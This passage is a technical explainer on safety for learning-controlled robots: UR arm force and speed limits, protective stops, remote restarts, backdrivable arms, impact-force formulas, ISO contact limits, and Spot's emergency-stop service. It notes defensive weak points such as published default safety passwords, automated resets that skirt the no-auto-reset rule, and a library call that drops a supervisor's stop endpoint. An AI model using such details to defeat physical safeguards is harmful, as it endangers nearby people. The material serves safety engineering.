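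The joints control their own torque to stay within this range, so the force limit can restrict a push without stopping the arm. If the force still exceeds the limit, the safety controller stops the robot after a fixed response time. The standard controller also moves the arm back to where it was before the force exceeded the limit, but Universal Robots states that this movement is not part of the safety function. If the standard controller has failed, the arm may stay where it stopped with someone's hand still trapped, so the integrator needs to provide another way to free that person.

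The force limit is intended for clamping, according to Universal Robots' *Robot Limits*. It can't prevent a brief peak in force when a moving arm hits something. An arm with 10 kg m/s of momentum that stops in 50 milliseconds exerts 200 newtons on average, even if its force limit is 120 newtons. Integrators therefore need to set the momentum and speed limits as well.

Fingers can also get trapped near the wrist, where the same torque produces more force. A wrist torque of 12 Nm produces 120 newtons at a tool 100 mm from the joint's axis, but 240 newtons on a finger caught 50 mm from it. Universal Robots has a separate function that limits the wrist's clamping torque. If someone disables it, the three wrist joints can exceed the force limit.

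As with Franka's reflexes, leaving an object out of the payload setting raises the real limit. If the gripper holds a 5 kg object that isn't included in the setting, an arm with a 120-newton limit can press down with 169 newtons, not counting any tolerance.

Each joint also has an internal torque limit that Universal Robots sets at the factory. Users can't see or change it, and exceeding it causes a category 0 stop, which cuts power immediately. Universal Robots can't know in advance what the arm will carry or who will stand nearby, so the integrator still has to set a suitable force limit.

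### Failure rates apply to functions

Universal Robots gives a rate below 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour for each safety function separately. That is less than one failure of a given function in 634 years of continuous operation, but up to 1.6 per year across a fleet of 1,000 arms running day and night. Such a failure can lead to an injury if the arm needs the function before anyone notices the fault.

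The rate covers only the robot's part of a function. If a light curtain triggers a stop, Universal Robots tells integrators to add the failure rates of the curtain and its wiring to the robot's rate. With 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for the curtain and 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ for a relay, the total could be up to 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. This is within the range for performance level d, but the architecture of the whole chain also has to meet the standard.

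Each safety function needs its own rating because it has its own sensors, calculation and response. The back-off movement, the gripper and the policy have no rating. An integrator who needs a speed limit at performance level d has to check the rating of the speed limit function and of every external device it depends on.

### When a policy streams an unsafe target

Suppose a policy on a laboratory computer sends joint targets 30 times a second, and one of them would take the tool quickly through a safety plane. The computer can send targets through the interface described in ROS's *ReverseInterface*. A script on the robot receives them and calls the function servoj, which moves the joints towards each target. In *servoj(q, a, v, t=0.002, lookahead_time=0.1, gain=300)*, Universal Robots recommends a new target every 2 milliseconds, or about 17 for each one this policy sends, and warns that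 noisy or infrequent targets can make the arm vibrate if the gain is high.

The standard controller responds first and can slow a movement to keep it within the hardware or safety limits while the arm still heads for its target, as Universal Robots' *Trajectory improvements for servoj()* explains. If slowing isn't enough, it can perform a protective stop, which halts the program but keeps the power on. Universal Robots' *All Robots Error Codes Directory* (2025) includes codes for positions close to joint limits or safety planes. Another code is for an arm that cannot follow its path, and the company's *C153 Position deviates from path* attributes this problem to a collision or a wrong setting.

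Universal Robots' term "protective stop" is misleading because it refers to stops that are not safety-related. The robot safety standard ISO 10218-1 uses the same term for a safety function triggered by a device such as a light curtain. Universal Robots calls that function a safeguard stop.

If the arm passes a safety limit anyway, the safety controller removes power. The functions table allows either a category 1 or a category 0 stop, but Universal Robots' guide to connecting the robots to factory safety networks lists only category 0 for limit violations. Integrators should plan for a category 0 stop, which has no controlled braking.

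| Response | Controller | Drive power | What has to happen before work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing | Standard | On | Nothing |
| Protective stop | Standard | On | Someone unlocks the stop, and the program continues from the same point |
| Safety violation or fault | Safety | Off | Someone restarts the safety system, turns on the power, releases the brakes and starts the program from the beginning |

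The standard controller does not prevent every violation. A very jerky stream of targets can push a joint outside its permitted torque range and trigger the safety system directly. Universal Robots lists noisy sensors and irregular communication as possible causes. The arm can therefore lose drive power even when every target is inside the permitted space, so a rate limiter in the policy's program is still useful.

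### Streaming torques directly

Universal Robots also lets outside programs command joint torques, through a function that takes new torques 500 times a second and compensates for gravity. The company gave NVIDIA early access to the function to build a gear-assembly demonstration that transferred from simulation to a real arm. According to Universal Robots' *direct_torque*, the function bypasses many of the robot's compliance features, and the user is responsible for keeping the arm within its safety limits. The arm stops if it violates one of those limits.

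A small torque error can quickly cause a speed violation. Suppose a controller applies 10 Nm too much to the base joint, the arm's inertia about that joint is 2 kg m², and the hand is 0.8 m away. The hand passes 250 mm/s after about 63 milliseconds, before a 30 Hz policy has sent two more commands. A speed check in the policy's loop might run only once before the safety controller detects the violation. The check is better placed in the 500 Hz loop, where it can slow the joint before the safety controller cuts the power.

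If the program misses a step, the robot returns to position control, and another command must specify how the arm continues or stops. Universal Robots recommends running the torque loop on the robot and sending it only targets or gains from outside. A network delay then makes a target late but does not interrupt the torque commands.

### Late and missing targets

In the interface described in the ROS documentation, the outside program sets a time-out in each message for how long the robot will wait for the next one. If the last command set a permitted speed of 0.25 m/s, the hand could travel 5 mm during a 20-millisecond time-out but 250 mm during a one-second time-out.

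An example script from Universal Robots has a separate check for old data. The outside program increases a counter as it runs, and the script halts if the counter doesn't change for 4 seconds. If the policy itself updates the counter, this check can detect a frozen policy even while another process keeps the connection alive. Four seconds is a long time if the arm is pressing on something, but a laboratory can shorten the limit.

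When the standard controller slows the arm, it can also delay targets. In the same script, a buffer holds about 1,000 targets. If the outside program adds 500 targets a second while the arm moves at half speed, the robot uses only 250 a second and the buffer fills in about 4 seconds. Each new target then waits behind about 4 seconds of earlier ones, so if the policy detects a person and sends a target that would stop the arm, the arm may not act on it for 4 seconds. Universal Robots recommends sending the current speed or the length of the queue back to the outside program so that it can slow down too. A stop command should bypass the queue.

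### Who may restart the arm

Universal Robots' *Stop recovery* shows how an outside program can clear protective stops and safety violations through the Dashboard Server, a network interface for remote commands. Someone must first enable the server and put the robot in remote-control mode. After an emergency stop, someone must also physically release the button.

Universal Robots' *Protective Stop Service Note* (2020) prohibits automatic resets of protective stops, so a program should not send these commands automatically. Trained personnel must find the cause, and a user must then take a deliberate action to resume. The company considers an application with daily protective stops wrongly designed and warns that ignoring the stops can void the warranty and product certifications.

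This rule conflicts with unattended robot learning, and the software does little to enforce it. According to Universal Robots' *Dashboard Server Remote Control Interface e-Series*, the robot reports an error after 50 protective stops of one type on the same joint within 8 hours, and then requires a 5-second wait before a remote unlock. The page is inconsistent about whether the wait also applies to every other protective stop. At one collision a minute, a policy would reach the threshold in 50 minutes, and an automated program could wait 5 seconds and continue.

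Open-source tools make automatic restarts easier. ROS's *Robot state helper* describes a program that can automate start-up steps such as releasing the brakes, and *Dashboard client* describes a command that restarts the safety system after a violation. According to the ROS documentation, users should first read the error log and check that a restart is safe. For unattended training, it is better to keep the policy's own force and speed limits low enough that ordinary bumps do not cause protective stops, and to wait for a person if a stop does occur.

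### The gripper and the rest of the application

Universal Robots warns that the safety system does not protect the end effector (the gripper or other tool) or monitor whether it and its cable work. The arm's force limit therefore does not limit how hard a gripper squeezes. The gripper needs its own force limit, and the integrator has to assess it separately.

Safeguard and emergency stops also affect the gripper differently. A safeguard stop leaves the tool's electrical connections unchanged, so a gripper closing on a finger can keep closing after the arm has stopped. An emergency stop cuts power to those connections, so the gripper may drop its load, as on the Franka arm.

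A sharp tool can injure someone even when the arm stays within its certified force limit. DGUV applies contact limits to the tool and workpiece as well as the arm, and considers pressure as well as force. A force of 120 newtons produces a pressure of 12 N/cm² on a 10 cm² pad, but 1,200 N/cm² on a 0.1 cm² edge.

Mounting an arm on a moving base can also make its safety limits less effective. The robot measures positions and speeds relative to its base, according to Universal Robots' *Configurable Safety Functions*. If a cart carries the arm toward a person at 0.5 m/s while the tool moves in the same direction at 0.25 m/s, the tool approaches the person at 0.75 m/s without exceeding a 0.25 m/s limit. A safety plane also moves with the cart, so it can't keep the tool away from a fixed workbench.

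For these reasons, the arm's certificates do not cover the finished application. Universal Robots describes an arm without an end effector as partly completed machinery, which is not allowed to carry the EU's CE mark. The integrator has to assess the arm, gripper, workpiece and surroundings together and use that assessment to choose the limits.

### Locking and checking the settings

A password protects the safety settings, but Universal Robots publishes the default password in *Unlock Safety Settings*. If a laboratory never changes it, anyone at the robot's screen can loosen the limits. According to Universal Robots' *Preparing the Robot Safety Settings*, a user changes a setting by unlocking the page, entering the value, applying it and confirming a restart.

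As on the Franka arm, a checksum shows whether someone has edited the limits. Universal Robots' *Robot Limits* suggests changing a value to see how the checksum changes. Before each session, operators can compare the current checksum with the one recorded after testing, but a match doesn't mean the original limits were right. The robot also raises an error if the safety system and the user interface have different checksums.

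The Dashboard Server has no command for editing a limit. It can load a file of installation settings, but this fails if the safety settings in the file need confirmation. A learning program with remote access can therefore restart the arm after it violates a speed limit, but cannot use these commands to raise that limit.

Integrators still have to test the limits on the real setup, including the gripper and load. For troubleshooting, Universal Robots suggests temporarily lowering the force limit to find movements that come close to causing a protective stop. If someone forgets to restore the setting, the arm will stop more often, but it will not push harder.

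Universal Robots' *Safety Notice* (2026), dated 24 March, reports that some network services kept running on software versions 5.17.0 to 5.25.0 even when the user interface marked them as disabled. New controllers ship with their ports closed. A laboratory that wants to prevent remote restarts should disable the Dashboard Server, then try to reach its port, 29999, from another computer.

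## Backdrivable and torque-limited arms

Franka and Universal Robots arms have strong motors and rely on separate checks to keep those motors from doing harm. Other arms have motors and gears that cannot push very hard. Most of these arms are also backdrivable, meaning that a person can move a joint by pushing on the arm, which turns the motor backwards through the gears. A weak motor limits how hard the arm can push even if the policy, controller and firmware all fail. This makes the arm less likely to crush someone, but it does little to soften a fast blow.

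### Blue: large motors and light gearing

Gealy, McKinley and colleagues built Blue, a human-sized arm with seven joints, at the University of California, Berkeley, and describe it in *Quasi-Direct Drive for Low-Cost Compliant Robotic Manipulation* (2019). They wanted an arm suited to robot learning, in which a policy often runs the arm into things during training. Blue has large, slow motors and toothed belts with a ratio of 7.125:1, whereas many robot arms use small, fast motors with gear ratios of around 100:1. Engineers call Blue's design quasi-direct drive because the motor is almost directly connected to the joint.

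Turning one of Blue's belt drives by hand takes 0.89 Nm, or a push of about 1.8 newtons half a metre from the joint. Because friction is low, the motor's current can also be used to estimate how hard the arm is pushing. In the worst case, friction makes the torque estimate for a two-motor link uncertain by 2.6 Nm, or about 5 newtons at half a metre.

The light gearing makes Blue weaker and less precise. Its shoulder motors can produce only about 20 Nm continuously without overheating. When the arm is stretched out, its own weight takes up most of that, leaving enough for a load of half a kilogram. For short periods the motors can produce about 35 Nm, so Blue can hold 2 kg at full reach for about two minutes and then needs seven minutes to cool. In 133 movements, the hand returned to within 3.7 mm of its starting point. The elbow could follow position commands that changed up to 7.5 times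 a second, compared with 2.3 for a human biceps.

### Reflected inertia

Gears multiply a motor's torque, but they also make its rotor feel heavier. Through N:1 gears, the rotor turns N times as fast as the joint, so anyone who pushes the joint has to accelerate the rotor N times as much. The gears also multiply the rotor's resistance by N on its way back to the joint. A rotor with inertia J_m therefore feels like

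J = N² J_m

Engineers call this the reflected inertia. A rotor of 10⁻⁴ kg m² has a reflected inertia of 1 kg m² through 100:1 gears, but only 0.01 kg m² through 10:1 gears. An inertia J resists a push at a distance r from the joint like a mass of J/r², so at half a metre this rotor feels like 4 kg through the 100:1 gears and 0.04 kg through the 10:1 gears.

Blue's rotors have more inertia, at 5 × 10⁻⁴ kg m² each. Two of them drive the shoulder lift, and together they feel like a mass of about 0.2 kg half a metre from the joint. With 100:1 gears they would feel like 40 kg, although a designer who chose such gears would also choose much smaller motors.

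Light gearing nearly eliminates the motors' share of the mass that hits a person, but a designer can reduce the links' share only by making them lighter or moving weight towards the base. Blue's links have an inertia of up to 0.75 kg m² about the shoulder, equivalent to 3 kg at half a metre. Gealy and colleagues estimate that Blue's belts, which let the motors sit closer to the shoulder, cut the moving inertia by about 30%.

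### Arms on sale in 2026

OpenArm 2.0 is an open-source arm from the Tokyo company Enactic. I2RT's YAM is the research arm with the 400-millisecond motor time-out. Both use motors from the same manufacturer, so the motor table in OpenArm's *Motor* also gives gear ratios and torques for the YAM's motors.

| | Blue | OpenArm 2.0 | YAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joints | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Gear ratios | 7.1:1 | 9:1, 10:1 and 40:1 | 10:1 and 40:1 |
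| Peak torque | About 35 Nm at the shoulder | 40, 7 and 27 Nm | 7 and 27 Nm |
| Payload | 2 kg continuous at mid-range | 4.1 kg for a minute, 6.0 kg for a few seconds | Not listed |
| Price | $3,328 in parts | $6,500 for two arms | From $2,999 |

Enactic's *OpenArm* listed a price of $6,500 in October 2025, and Humanoid Guide's *OpenArm 02* lists the same price for the 2026 version. Each arm weighs 5.5 kg and reaches 633 mm, according to MyBotShop's *OpenArm Open Source Humanoid Robot Arm by Enactic*. Gealy and colleagues expected Blue to sell for less than $5,000 if a factory made at least 1,500 units.

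Sellers use the term "quasi-direct drive" loosely. *Development of a Novel Impedance-Controlled Quasi-Direct-Drive Robot Hand* (2023) gives a general rule that the gear ratio should be below 10:1 and friction negligible. *RoboCopilot* (2025), on a two-armed research robot, applies the term to 40:1 motors as well. OpenArm's *Project Overview* advertises quasi-direct-drive joints, but the project's motor page states that the 40:1 motor is not quasi-direct drive. A 40:1 ratio multiplies the rotor's inertia by 1,600, compared with 81 for a 9:1 ratio.

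The YAM has 40:1 motors in its first three joints, yet software lets a user push it around with little effort. According to I2RT's *YAM Arm Series*, the program supports the arm's weight and cancels friction by adding up to 0.3 Nm in the direction a joint is already moving. If the friction setting is too high, a joint can start to creep on its own. I2RT's software also sets the gripper's default force limit of 50 newtons, by detecting a stalled motor and reducing its torque. Unlike a physical limit, these features work only while the software is running. A buyer can test how backdrivable an arm is without software assistance by supporting it, switching off the power and pushing each joint.

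Some arms are both cheap and easy to push, but they are very weak. *TinyARM-X* (Kosanovic and Chagas Vaz, 2026) describes a desktop arm, built for less than $350, that starts to move at a push of 1.4 newtons and keeps moving at 0.7. Those low forces depend on software compensation, and the seven-joint version can carry only 33.5 grams.

### How hard an arm hits

The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 includes a simple formula for the force of a collision between a robot and a person. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive it by treating the robot and the body part as two masses, m_R and m_H, with a spring of stiffness k between them to represent skin and flesh:

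1. The robot moves at speed v and the body part is at rest. The spring compresses until both move at the same speed. Because momentum is conserved, that speed is m_R v / (m_R + m_H).
2. The two masses together now have less kinetic energy than the robot had before. The difference is ½μv², where μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H) is called the reduced mass.
3. The spring has absorbed this energy. A spring that pushes with force F stores F²/2k.
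4. Setting the two energies equal gives the peak force:

F = v √(μk)

Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, list the specification's constants, including an effective mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre for a hand. If a robot with an effective mass of 4 kg hits the hand at 1 m/s, the reduced mass μ is 0.52 kg and the peak force is about 198 newtons.

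The specification estimates a robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus the payload. For Blue, which weighs 8.7 kg, this gives a little over 4 kg without a load. The estimate has no term for the gear ratio, so it omits the reflected inertia of the rotors, which can add several kilograms to the effective mass of a light, heavily geared arm. A more exact method uses the arm's full inertia in its current pose, which can include the reflected inertia.

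How much the robot's mass affects the peak force depends on what the robot hits. The table shows the peak force at 1 m/s for a free hand, a hand lying on a tabletop and a person's chest. The hand on the tabletop cannot move away, so the calculation treats its mass as infinite.

| Effective mass of the robot | Free hand | Hand on a table | Chest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 168 N | 274 N | 156 N |
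| 4 kg | 198 N | 548 N | 302 N |
| 20 kg | 209 N | 1,225 N | 577 N |

A robot twenty times heavier hits a free hand only about 25% harder, because the impact pushes the light hand away. Low reflected inertia therefore helps little with a free hand, but much more when the body part is heavy or pinned. In all three cases the force is proportional to speed, so halving the speed halves the force.

### Pain thresholds and the 2025 standard

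The force limits in ISO/TS 15066 draw on a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed slowly on 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure became painful. The limits for sustained contact range from 65 newtons on the face to 220 on the thigh, with 140 for the hand and chest. The limits for contacts shorter than half a second are at least twice as high because tissue tolerates brief loads better.

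The 198-newton blow is within the 280-newton limit for a brief knock on a free hand. The limit is 140 newtons for a hand that stays trapped against a table, and a 4 kg robot would have to approach at no more than 0.26 m/s to stay within that limit.

In 2025 ISO moved the contact limits into Annex M of ISO 10218-2, the standard for complete robot installations. Zanella and colleagues report that the values did not change. The contents pages of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) mark Annex M as informative (guidance, not a requirement) and list a separate annex on validating installations that rely on force limits. The revision also dropped the idea of a "collaborative robot". Only an application can be collaborative, so an arm does not qualify just because it is backdrivable. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the EU listed the new standards in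 its Official Journal on 7 September 2026, so manufacturers can use them to show conformity with the Machinery Directive.

The limits are still disputed. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2020) notes that many people in the field consider them too strict, while newer research has found lower pain thresholds and large differences between people. The Mainz study also tested only slow pressure, so the doubled limit for impacts did not come from it. Fraunhofer IFF (2021) helped fill this gap by testing over 100 people with a pendulum as well as a pressure gauge from 2015 to 2019, then calculating separate limits for impact and pinching at all 29 points.

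The formula also only roughly predicts how hard a real arm hits. Svarny and colleagues drove two industrial arms, a UR10e and a KUKA LBR iiwa, down onto a force-measuring device fixed to a table and recorded 934 impacts at 0.2 to 0.4 m/s. At the same speed, the force could more than double from one part of the workspace to another, and it was highest low down and close to the base. The formula overestimated the force at some positions and underestimated it at others. Integrators therefore need to measure the force where contact is likely.

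### Why a reflex comes too late for the first peak

A collision has two phases. First, the moving arm and the body part squash the tissue between them. Then the arm may keep pressing, especially if the person is trapped against something. *Safe Robot Reflexes* (Vorndamme, Melone et al.) argues that the first phase is too brief for the control system to reduce the contact force, so reflexes are useful only in the second. A designer can reduce the first-phase force beforehand by lowering the speed, choosing a pose with less effective mass, padding the arm or adding a spring to the drive.

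The two-mass model shows how little time there is. The force peaks after

t = (π/2) √(μ/k)

For the 4 kg robot and the free hand, the contact force peaks after about 4 milliseconds. A 1 kHz controller runs four times before then, and a 30 Hz policy will probably not run at all. Even if the arm detected the contact at once, a joint could change its torque by only about 4 Nm before the peak at the Franka arm's maximum torque rate of 1,000 Nm/s. Half a metre from the joint, that would remove less than 1% of the arm's momentum.

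The Technical University of Munich's *IROS 2022 Experiment Description* reports collisions between a Franka Panda arm and a force-measuring device that imitated a forehead, a calf or an abdomen. The researchers compared nine ways for the arm to react. In the simplest, the arm held the position it was in when it detected contact. In others it went limp, yielded to the push or pulled back, and some combined two of these. They ran each test ten times.

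| Forehead target, 0.25 m/s | Peak force | Average force after half a second |
|---|---|---|
| Plain stop | 150 N | 49 N |
| The other eight reactions | 139 to 150 N | About 1 N or less |

The choice of reaction barely affected the peak, but it determined whether the arm kept pressing. A plain stop, like the one a Franka reflex triggers, can therefore leave a person pinned. Vorndamme and colleagues point out that stopping is the only standardized reaction to a collision, and that most real injuries, especially fatal ones, come from the crushing phase.

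At 0.15 m/s, the peaks on the forehead target varied more, from 74 to 97 newtons, but a small change in the set-up is a more likely explanation than the robot's reactions. The three lowest peaks came from reactions that begin in the same way as others in the test, and Svarny and colleagues designed these three after seeing the results for the other six. One of the three yields to the push and locks only after the arm has moved 2 cm away. Its peak was 79 newtons, compared with 97 for yielding alone, but the locking came after the peak and so cannot have lowered it. Svarny and colleagues think that a robot's response is probably fast enough to affect the first phase, but they did not isolate this effect.

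The arm also underestimated contact force. At 0.25 m/s on the forehead target, its force estimates peaked at 71 to 77 newtons, about half of what the external device measured. A laboratory that checks the contact limits using only the robot's log could approve a speed twice as high as those limits allow.

These results cast doubt on Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi's proposal for making arms faster. Their controller makes the arm behave as if it had less mass, and they enter that lower mass in the ISO formula to justify a higher speed. The controller can make the arm yield more easily to a slow push, but to lower the peak force, it would need to measure the contact and respond within a few milliseconds. An integrator should therefore confirm the effect with a force-measuring device before raising the speed.

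Backdrivable arms have an advantage in the second phase because a trapped person can push the arm away against only a little friction if the motors are off. If the motors are still on, the person also has to overcome the torque they apply. Blue's gripper, for example, can close with 60 newtons, but 24 newtons is enough to push it open when its motor isn't resisting.

### What a weak motor does not prevent

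Even with a torque limit, an arm can build up energy over a long swing. A torque of 10 Nm applied over 1 radian (57 degrees) adds 10 joules. If the arm has an inertia of 1 kg m², it is then turning at 4.5 rad/s, and the robot's hand, half a metre from the joint, is moving at 2.2 m/s. At that distance, the same torque gives a steady push of only 20 newtons, but in a collision the robot's hand has an effective mass of 4 kg and hits a person's free hand with a force of about 440 newtons, well above the 280-newton limit.

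Svarny and colleagues found the same weakness in certified force limits. With the UR10e's limit set to 120 newtons, 21 of its 345 impacts exceeded 500 newtons, at speeds of no more than 0.4 m/s. On the KUKA arm, lowering the permitted external torque from 30 to 10 Nm reduced the average impact force by only about 5%.

A motor's top speed is roughly proportional to its supply voltage, but this limit is usually far too high to protect people. At 48 volts, Blue's motors can turn a joint at up to about 4.8 rad/s, which moves an outstretched hand at 3.4 m/s. To keep the hand below 0.25 m/s by voltage alone, a builder would have to lower the supply to about 3.6 volts. The two shoulder motors could then produce only about 4 Nm, but the outstretched arm needs about 17 Nm to hold itself up. A builder can also raise the speed limit by accident by using a higher supply voltage. OpenArm's largest motor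 accepts either 24 or 48 volts, and its no-load speed is 160 revolutions per minute at 24 volts and 320 at 48.

The pain threshold depends on the size and shape of the contact area (DGUV, 2019), so keeping the force low gives little protection from a blade. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of Universal Robots asks whether an application is acceptable if a "wimpy" robot handles a knife. The robot's weakness alone doesn't make the application acceptable, since a person can cut meat with very little force.

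The low friction that lets a person push an arm away also lets the arm fall when it loses power. If Blue lost power while stretched out and nothing slowed its fall, the hand would reach nearly 3 m/s after dropping 300 mm, which is faster than the 2.1 m/s Gealy and colleagues list as the arm's peak speed. An emergency stop that cuts power to such an arm can therefore cause the blow it was meant to prevent. Brakes solve this but add weight and cost. Another solution is a mechanism that balances the arm's weight. The PR2, an older two-armed research robot, had one, which also let its designers use smaller motors.

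Barrett makes a backdrivable arm with low-friction cable drives. The company calls the arm one of the safest available but also writes that "no robotic arm should be considered 'safe'".

### Springs, clutches, supplies and stops

Designers can add other physical limits to an arm:

| Part | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Series elastic drive | The rotor's contribution to an impact | The mass of the links, and speed |
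| Slip clutch | The torque that passes through a joint | Speed and position |
| Current-limited supply | The total electrical power | The torque of a motor that is standing still |
| Mechanical stop | The joint's range | Speed and force within that range |

A **series elastic drive** has a spring between the gears and the joint. In a collision the spring deflects, so the person feels the inertia of the links at once but that of the rotor only gradually. The joint torque can be calculated from the spring's deflection. Gealy and colleagues considered this design for Blue but doubted that anyone could make it cheaply. The spring also slows the arm's response and stores energy. A spring with a stiffness of 300 Nm per radian holds 1.5 joules at 30 Nm, which it can release suddenly if an obstacle gives way.

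A **slip clutch** has two surfaces that slide when the torque passes a set value. It protects the gears from outside blows as well as from the motor. After it slips, a sensor on the motor side no longer shows the true angle of the joint. Blue's belts can also skip, though its designers regard this as a fault to fix. One skipped tooth on the larger pulley shifts the joint by about 3 degrees, which puts an outstretched hand almost 40 mm from the position the controller calculates. Blue has no second sensor on the joint to detect the error.

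Current-limited supplies restrict torque less than they seem to, because a motor drive can turn a small current at high voltage into a larger current at low voltage. A stalled motor's torque rises with the square root of the power it receives, so a large cut in power reduces torque much less. Limiting Blue's 48-volt supply from 8 amps to 1 would still leave enough power for about 23 Nm at the shoulder. On the low-cost arms, the servos' current settings limit torque more directly, but software can change them.

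**Mechanical stops** are blocks that a joint hits at the end of its range. OpenArm has them on every joint. Software can't move them, but they have to absorb the arm's energy over a very short distance. If the arm with 10 joules hits a stop that yields by 1 degree, the average torque is more than 570 Nm, even though the motor never applied more than 10 Nm. The rotor's energy also passes through the gears as it stops, so stops suit lightly geared arms better. A firmware limit set a few degrees before the stop can prevent most of these impacts.

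### When a standard accepts physical limits

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 gives manufacturers some credit for physical limits. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, explain that it creates a group of weak robots called Class I. A robot belongs to this class only if it meets three conditions:

- Its moving parts weigh 10 kg or less.
- Its tool can move no faster than 250 mm/s.
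- It can press with no more than 50 newtons.

Fifty newtons is below the pain threshold at every point in the Mainz study. The manufacturer has to judge the robot by the most it can physically do, ignoring any safety function that limits it. In return, the robot's safety functions need only reach performance level b, which a single channel without self-monitoring can achieve. The usual requirement for all other industrial robots is level d.

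Blue and OpenArm are light enough for Class I but far too fast. Blue can also press with more than 50 newtons when its elbow is bent. Even the TinyARM-X, which can lift very little, moves at up to 0.77 m/s and would fail the speed condition. An arm slow enough to pass would be of little use for most of the household tasks Blue's designers had in mind, so learning arms of this kind will still need a speed limit in software or firmware.

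Class I status also does not cover the tool. Ferraro and colleagues warn that a dangerous application may need level c or higher, whatever the robot's class. A protective stop that depends on both a level b robot and a level c gripper reaches level b at most. To reach a higher level, the integrator has to improve the robot's safety function or add a separate device that meets that level.

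## Legged robots and humanoids, which fall when power is cut

If every other limit on an industrial arm fails, a safety controller can cut the drive power, which closes the brakes and holds the arm in place. Some backdrivable arms drop when power is cut, but their bases stay fixed. A legged robot stays upright because its motors constantly correct its balance, so cutting the power makes the whole robot fall, along with anything it is carrying.

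### The energy of a fall

When a robot of mass m falls and its centre of mass drops by a height h, it releases energy of

E = mgh

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A 60 kg humanoid whose centre of mass drops 0.7 m releases about 410 joules. A backdrivable arm with only 10 joules can already hit a free hand harder than the contact limits allow.

If the legs go limp and the body drops almost freely, the fall takes about 0.38 seconds and ends at 3.7 m/s. If a falling robot with an effective mass of 20 kg hits someone's chest, the ISO collision formula gives a rough estimate of 2,100 newtons for the peak force, compared with a limit of 280 newtons for brief contact there.

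If the motors instead lower the body over two seconds, it descends at about 0.35 m/s. The robot has less than 4 joules of kinetic energy, and the same formula gives a force of about 200 newtons. But the battery, motors, sensors and balance program must keep working for those two seconds.

Locking the joints is no safer. If the robot's centre of mass is not above its feet, it topples in one rigid piece. The head of a 1.8 m robot with evenly spread weight would hit the floor at about 7.3 m/s.

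A walking robot can't stop instantly either. In a common simplified model, the robot's mass moves at speed v and at a constant height h above the ground. If the front edge of the foot is a distance d ahead of the mass, the robot can come to rest without another step only if

v ≤ d √(g/h)

With d = 0.12 m and h = 0.9 m, the highest speed is 0.4 m/s. A robot walking at 1 m/s therefore has to take at least one more step before it can stand still or kneel. A backup controller has to take over while the robot can still take that step.

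| Response to a fault | What has to keep working | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Cut power at once | The power switch | The robot falls |
| Lock the joints | Brakes or motors | The robot topples if it is off balance |
| Stand still and keep balancing | Battery, motors, sensors and balance program | A second fault makes the robot fall |
| Sit or kneel, then cut power | The same parts, for a few seconds | The descent fails, or someone is underneath |

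### Spot's emergency-stop service

Spot is a four-legged inspection robot from Boston Dynamics. The company's developer documentation explains in detail how the robot chooses between sitting down and cutting power. Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* describes a software stop that depends on regular messages from one or more outside programs, which the company calls endpoints. It works in four steps:

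1. A program tells the robot exactly how many endpoints to expect and sets a time-out for each.
2. Every endpoint registers with the robot.
3. Each endpoint checks in repeatedly and sends a stop level. `NONE` permits motor power, `SETTLE_THEN_CUT` makes the robot try to stop and sit before the power goes off, and `CUT` removes power immediately.
4. The robot permits motor power only while every endpoint's latest message is `NONE` and no time-out has expired.

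The robot answers each check-in with a new number, and the endpoint has to return that number with every binary digit flipped, so that 0101 becomes 1010. A correct reply shows that messages are getting through in both directions. If a faulty program keeps repeating an old message, the returned number is wrong and the time-out keeps running.

When a time-out expires, the robot first tries to sit. A second timer then cuts the power whatever position the robot is in. According to a protocol file from Boston Dynamics (2022), developers can set this second timer. The default is the time the robot should need to reach a safe state, typically 3 to 4 seconds. If the robot fails to sit, it may fall when the power is cut, but its motors won't stay on indefinitely.

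The Python library from Boston Dynamics (2023) checks in three times per time-out period by default, so one lost message does not stop the robot. If the time-out is 3 seconds and the program crashes just after a check-in, the robot starts to sit after 3 seconds and loses power after 6 or 7. At 1 m/s, it could walk 3 m before it started to sit.

Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* encourages developers to send short-lived movement commands and renew them continually. If each command expires after half a second and the program sending them crashes, the robot walks only about half a metre before it begins to stop. The company also recommends letting the robot lower itself to the ground before cutting power, where possible. An immediate cut is better if a leg has trapped someone's hand or the balance program is causing the dangerous movement.

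### Check-ins from a program that has frozen

Like the time-outs on low-cost arms, Spot's time-out can fail to trigger when the policy freezes, because the Python library sends check-ins from a background thread that can keep running.

Developers can prevent this by giving the library a function to call before each check-in. The check-ins stop if the function returns false, but the default function always returns true. A better one would return false when the policy's last action is more than, say, 200 milliseconds old, and the robot would sit once the time-out expired.

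A program can also weaken the stop by changing its settings. Spot's firmware verifies the messages from one special endpoint, but allows that endpoint a time-out of up to 65,530 seconds, or more than 18 hours. The library's `force_simple_setup` function replaces the existing configuration with a single endpoint, so if a laboratory has registered a supervisor's stop button as a second endpoint, the function removes it.

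Boston Dynamics' documents are inconsistent about what happens if someone tries to change the configuration while the motors are on. The 2022 protocol file says the robot rejects the change, while *Robot Services* warns that the motors lose power abruptly. Developers should have the robot sit and turn off its motors before changing the configuration.

Since software version 3.3, Spot can operate without this service. Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service* describes a newer alternative that triggers a series of actions when messages stop. In its example, the robot records the event after 10 seconds, starts to walk back after 15, shuts off its motors after 25 and turns itself off after 60. Spot can also operate without any such rule, and users may remove the ones the robot creates automatically. A developer who removes them should test what the robot does when the network cable is unplugged.

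### Spot's wired stop and its safety rating

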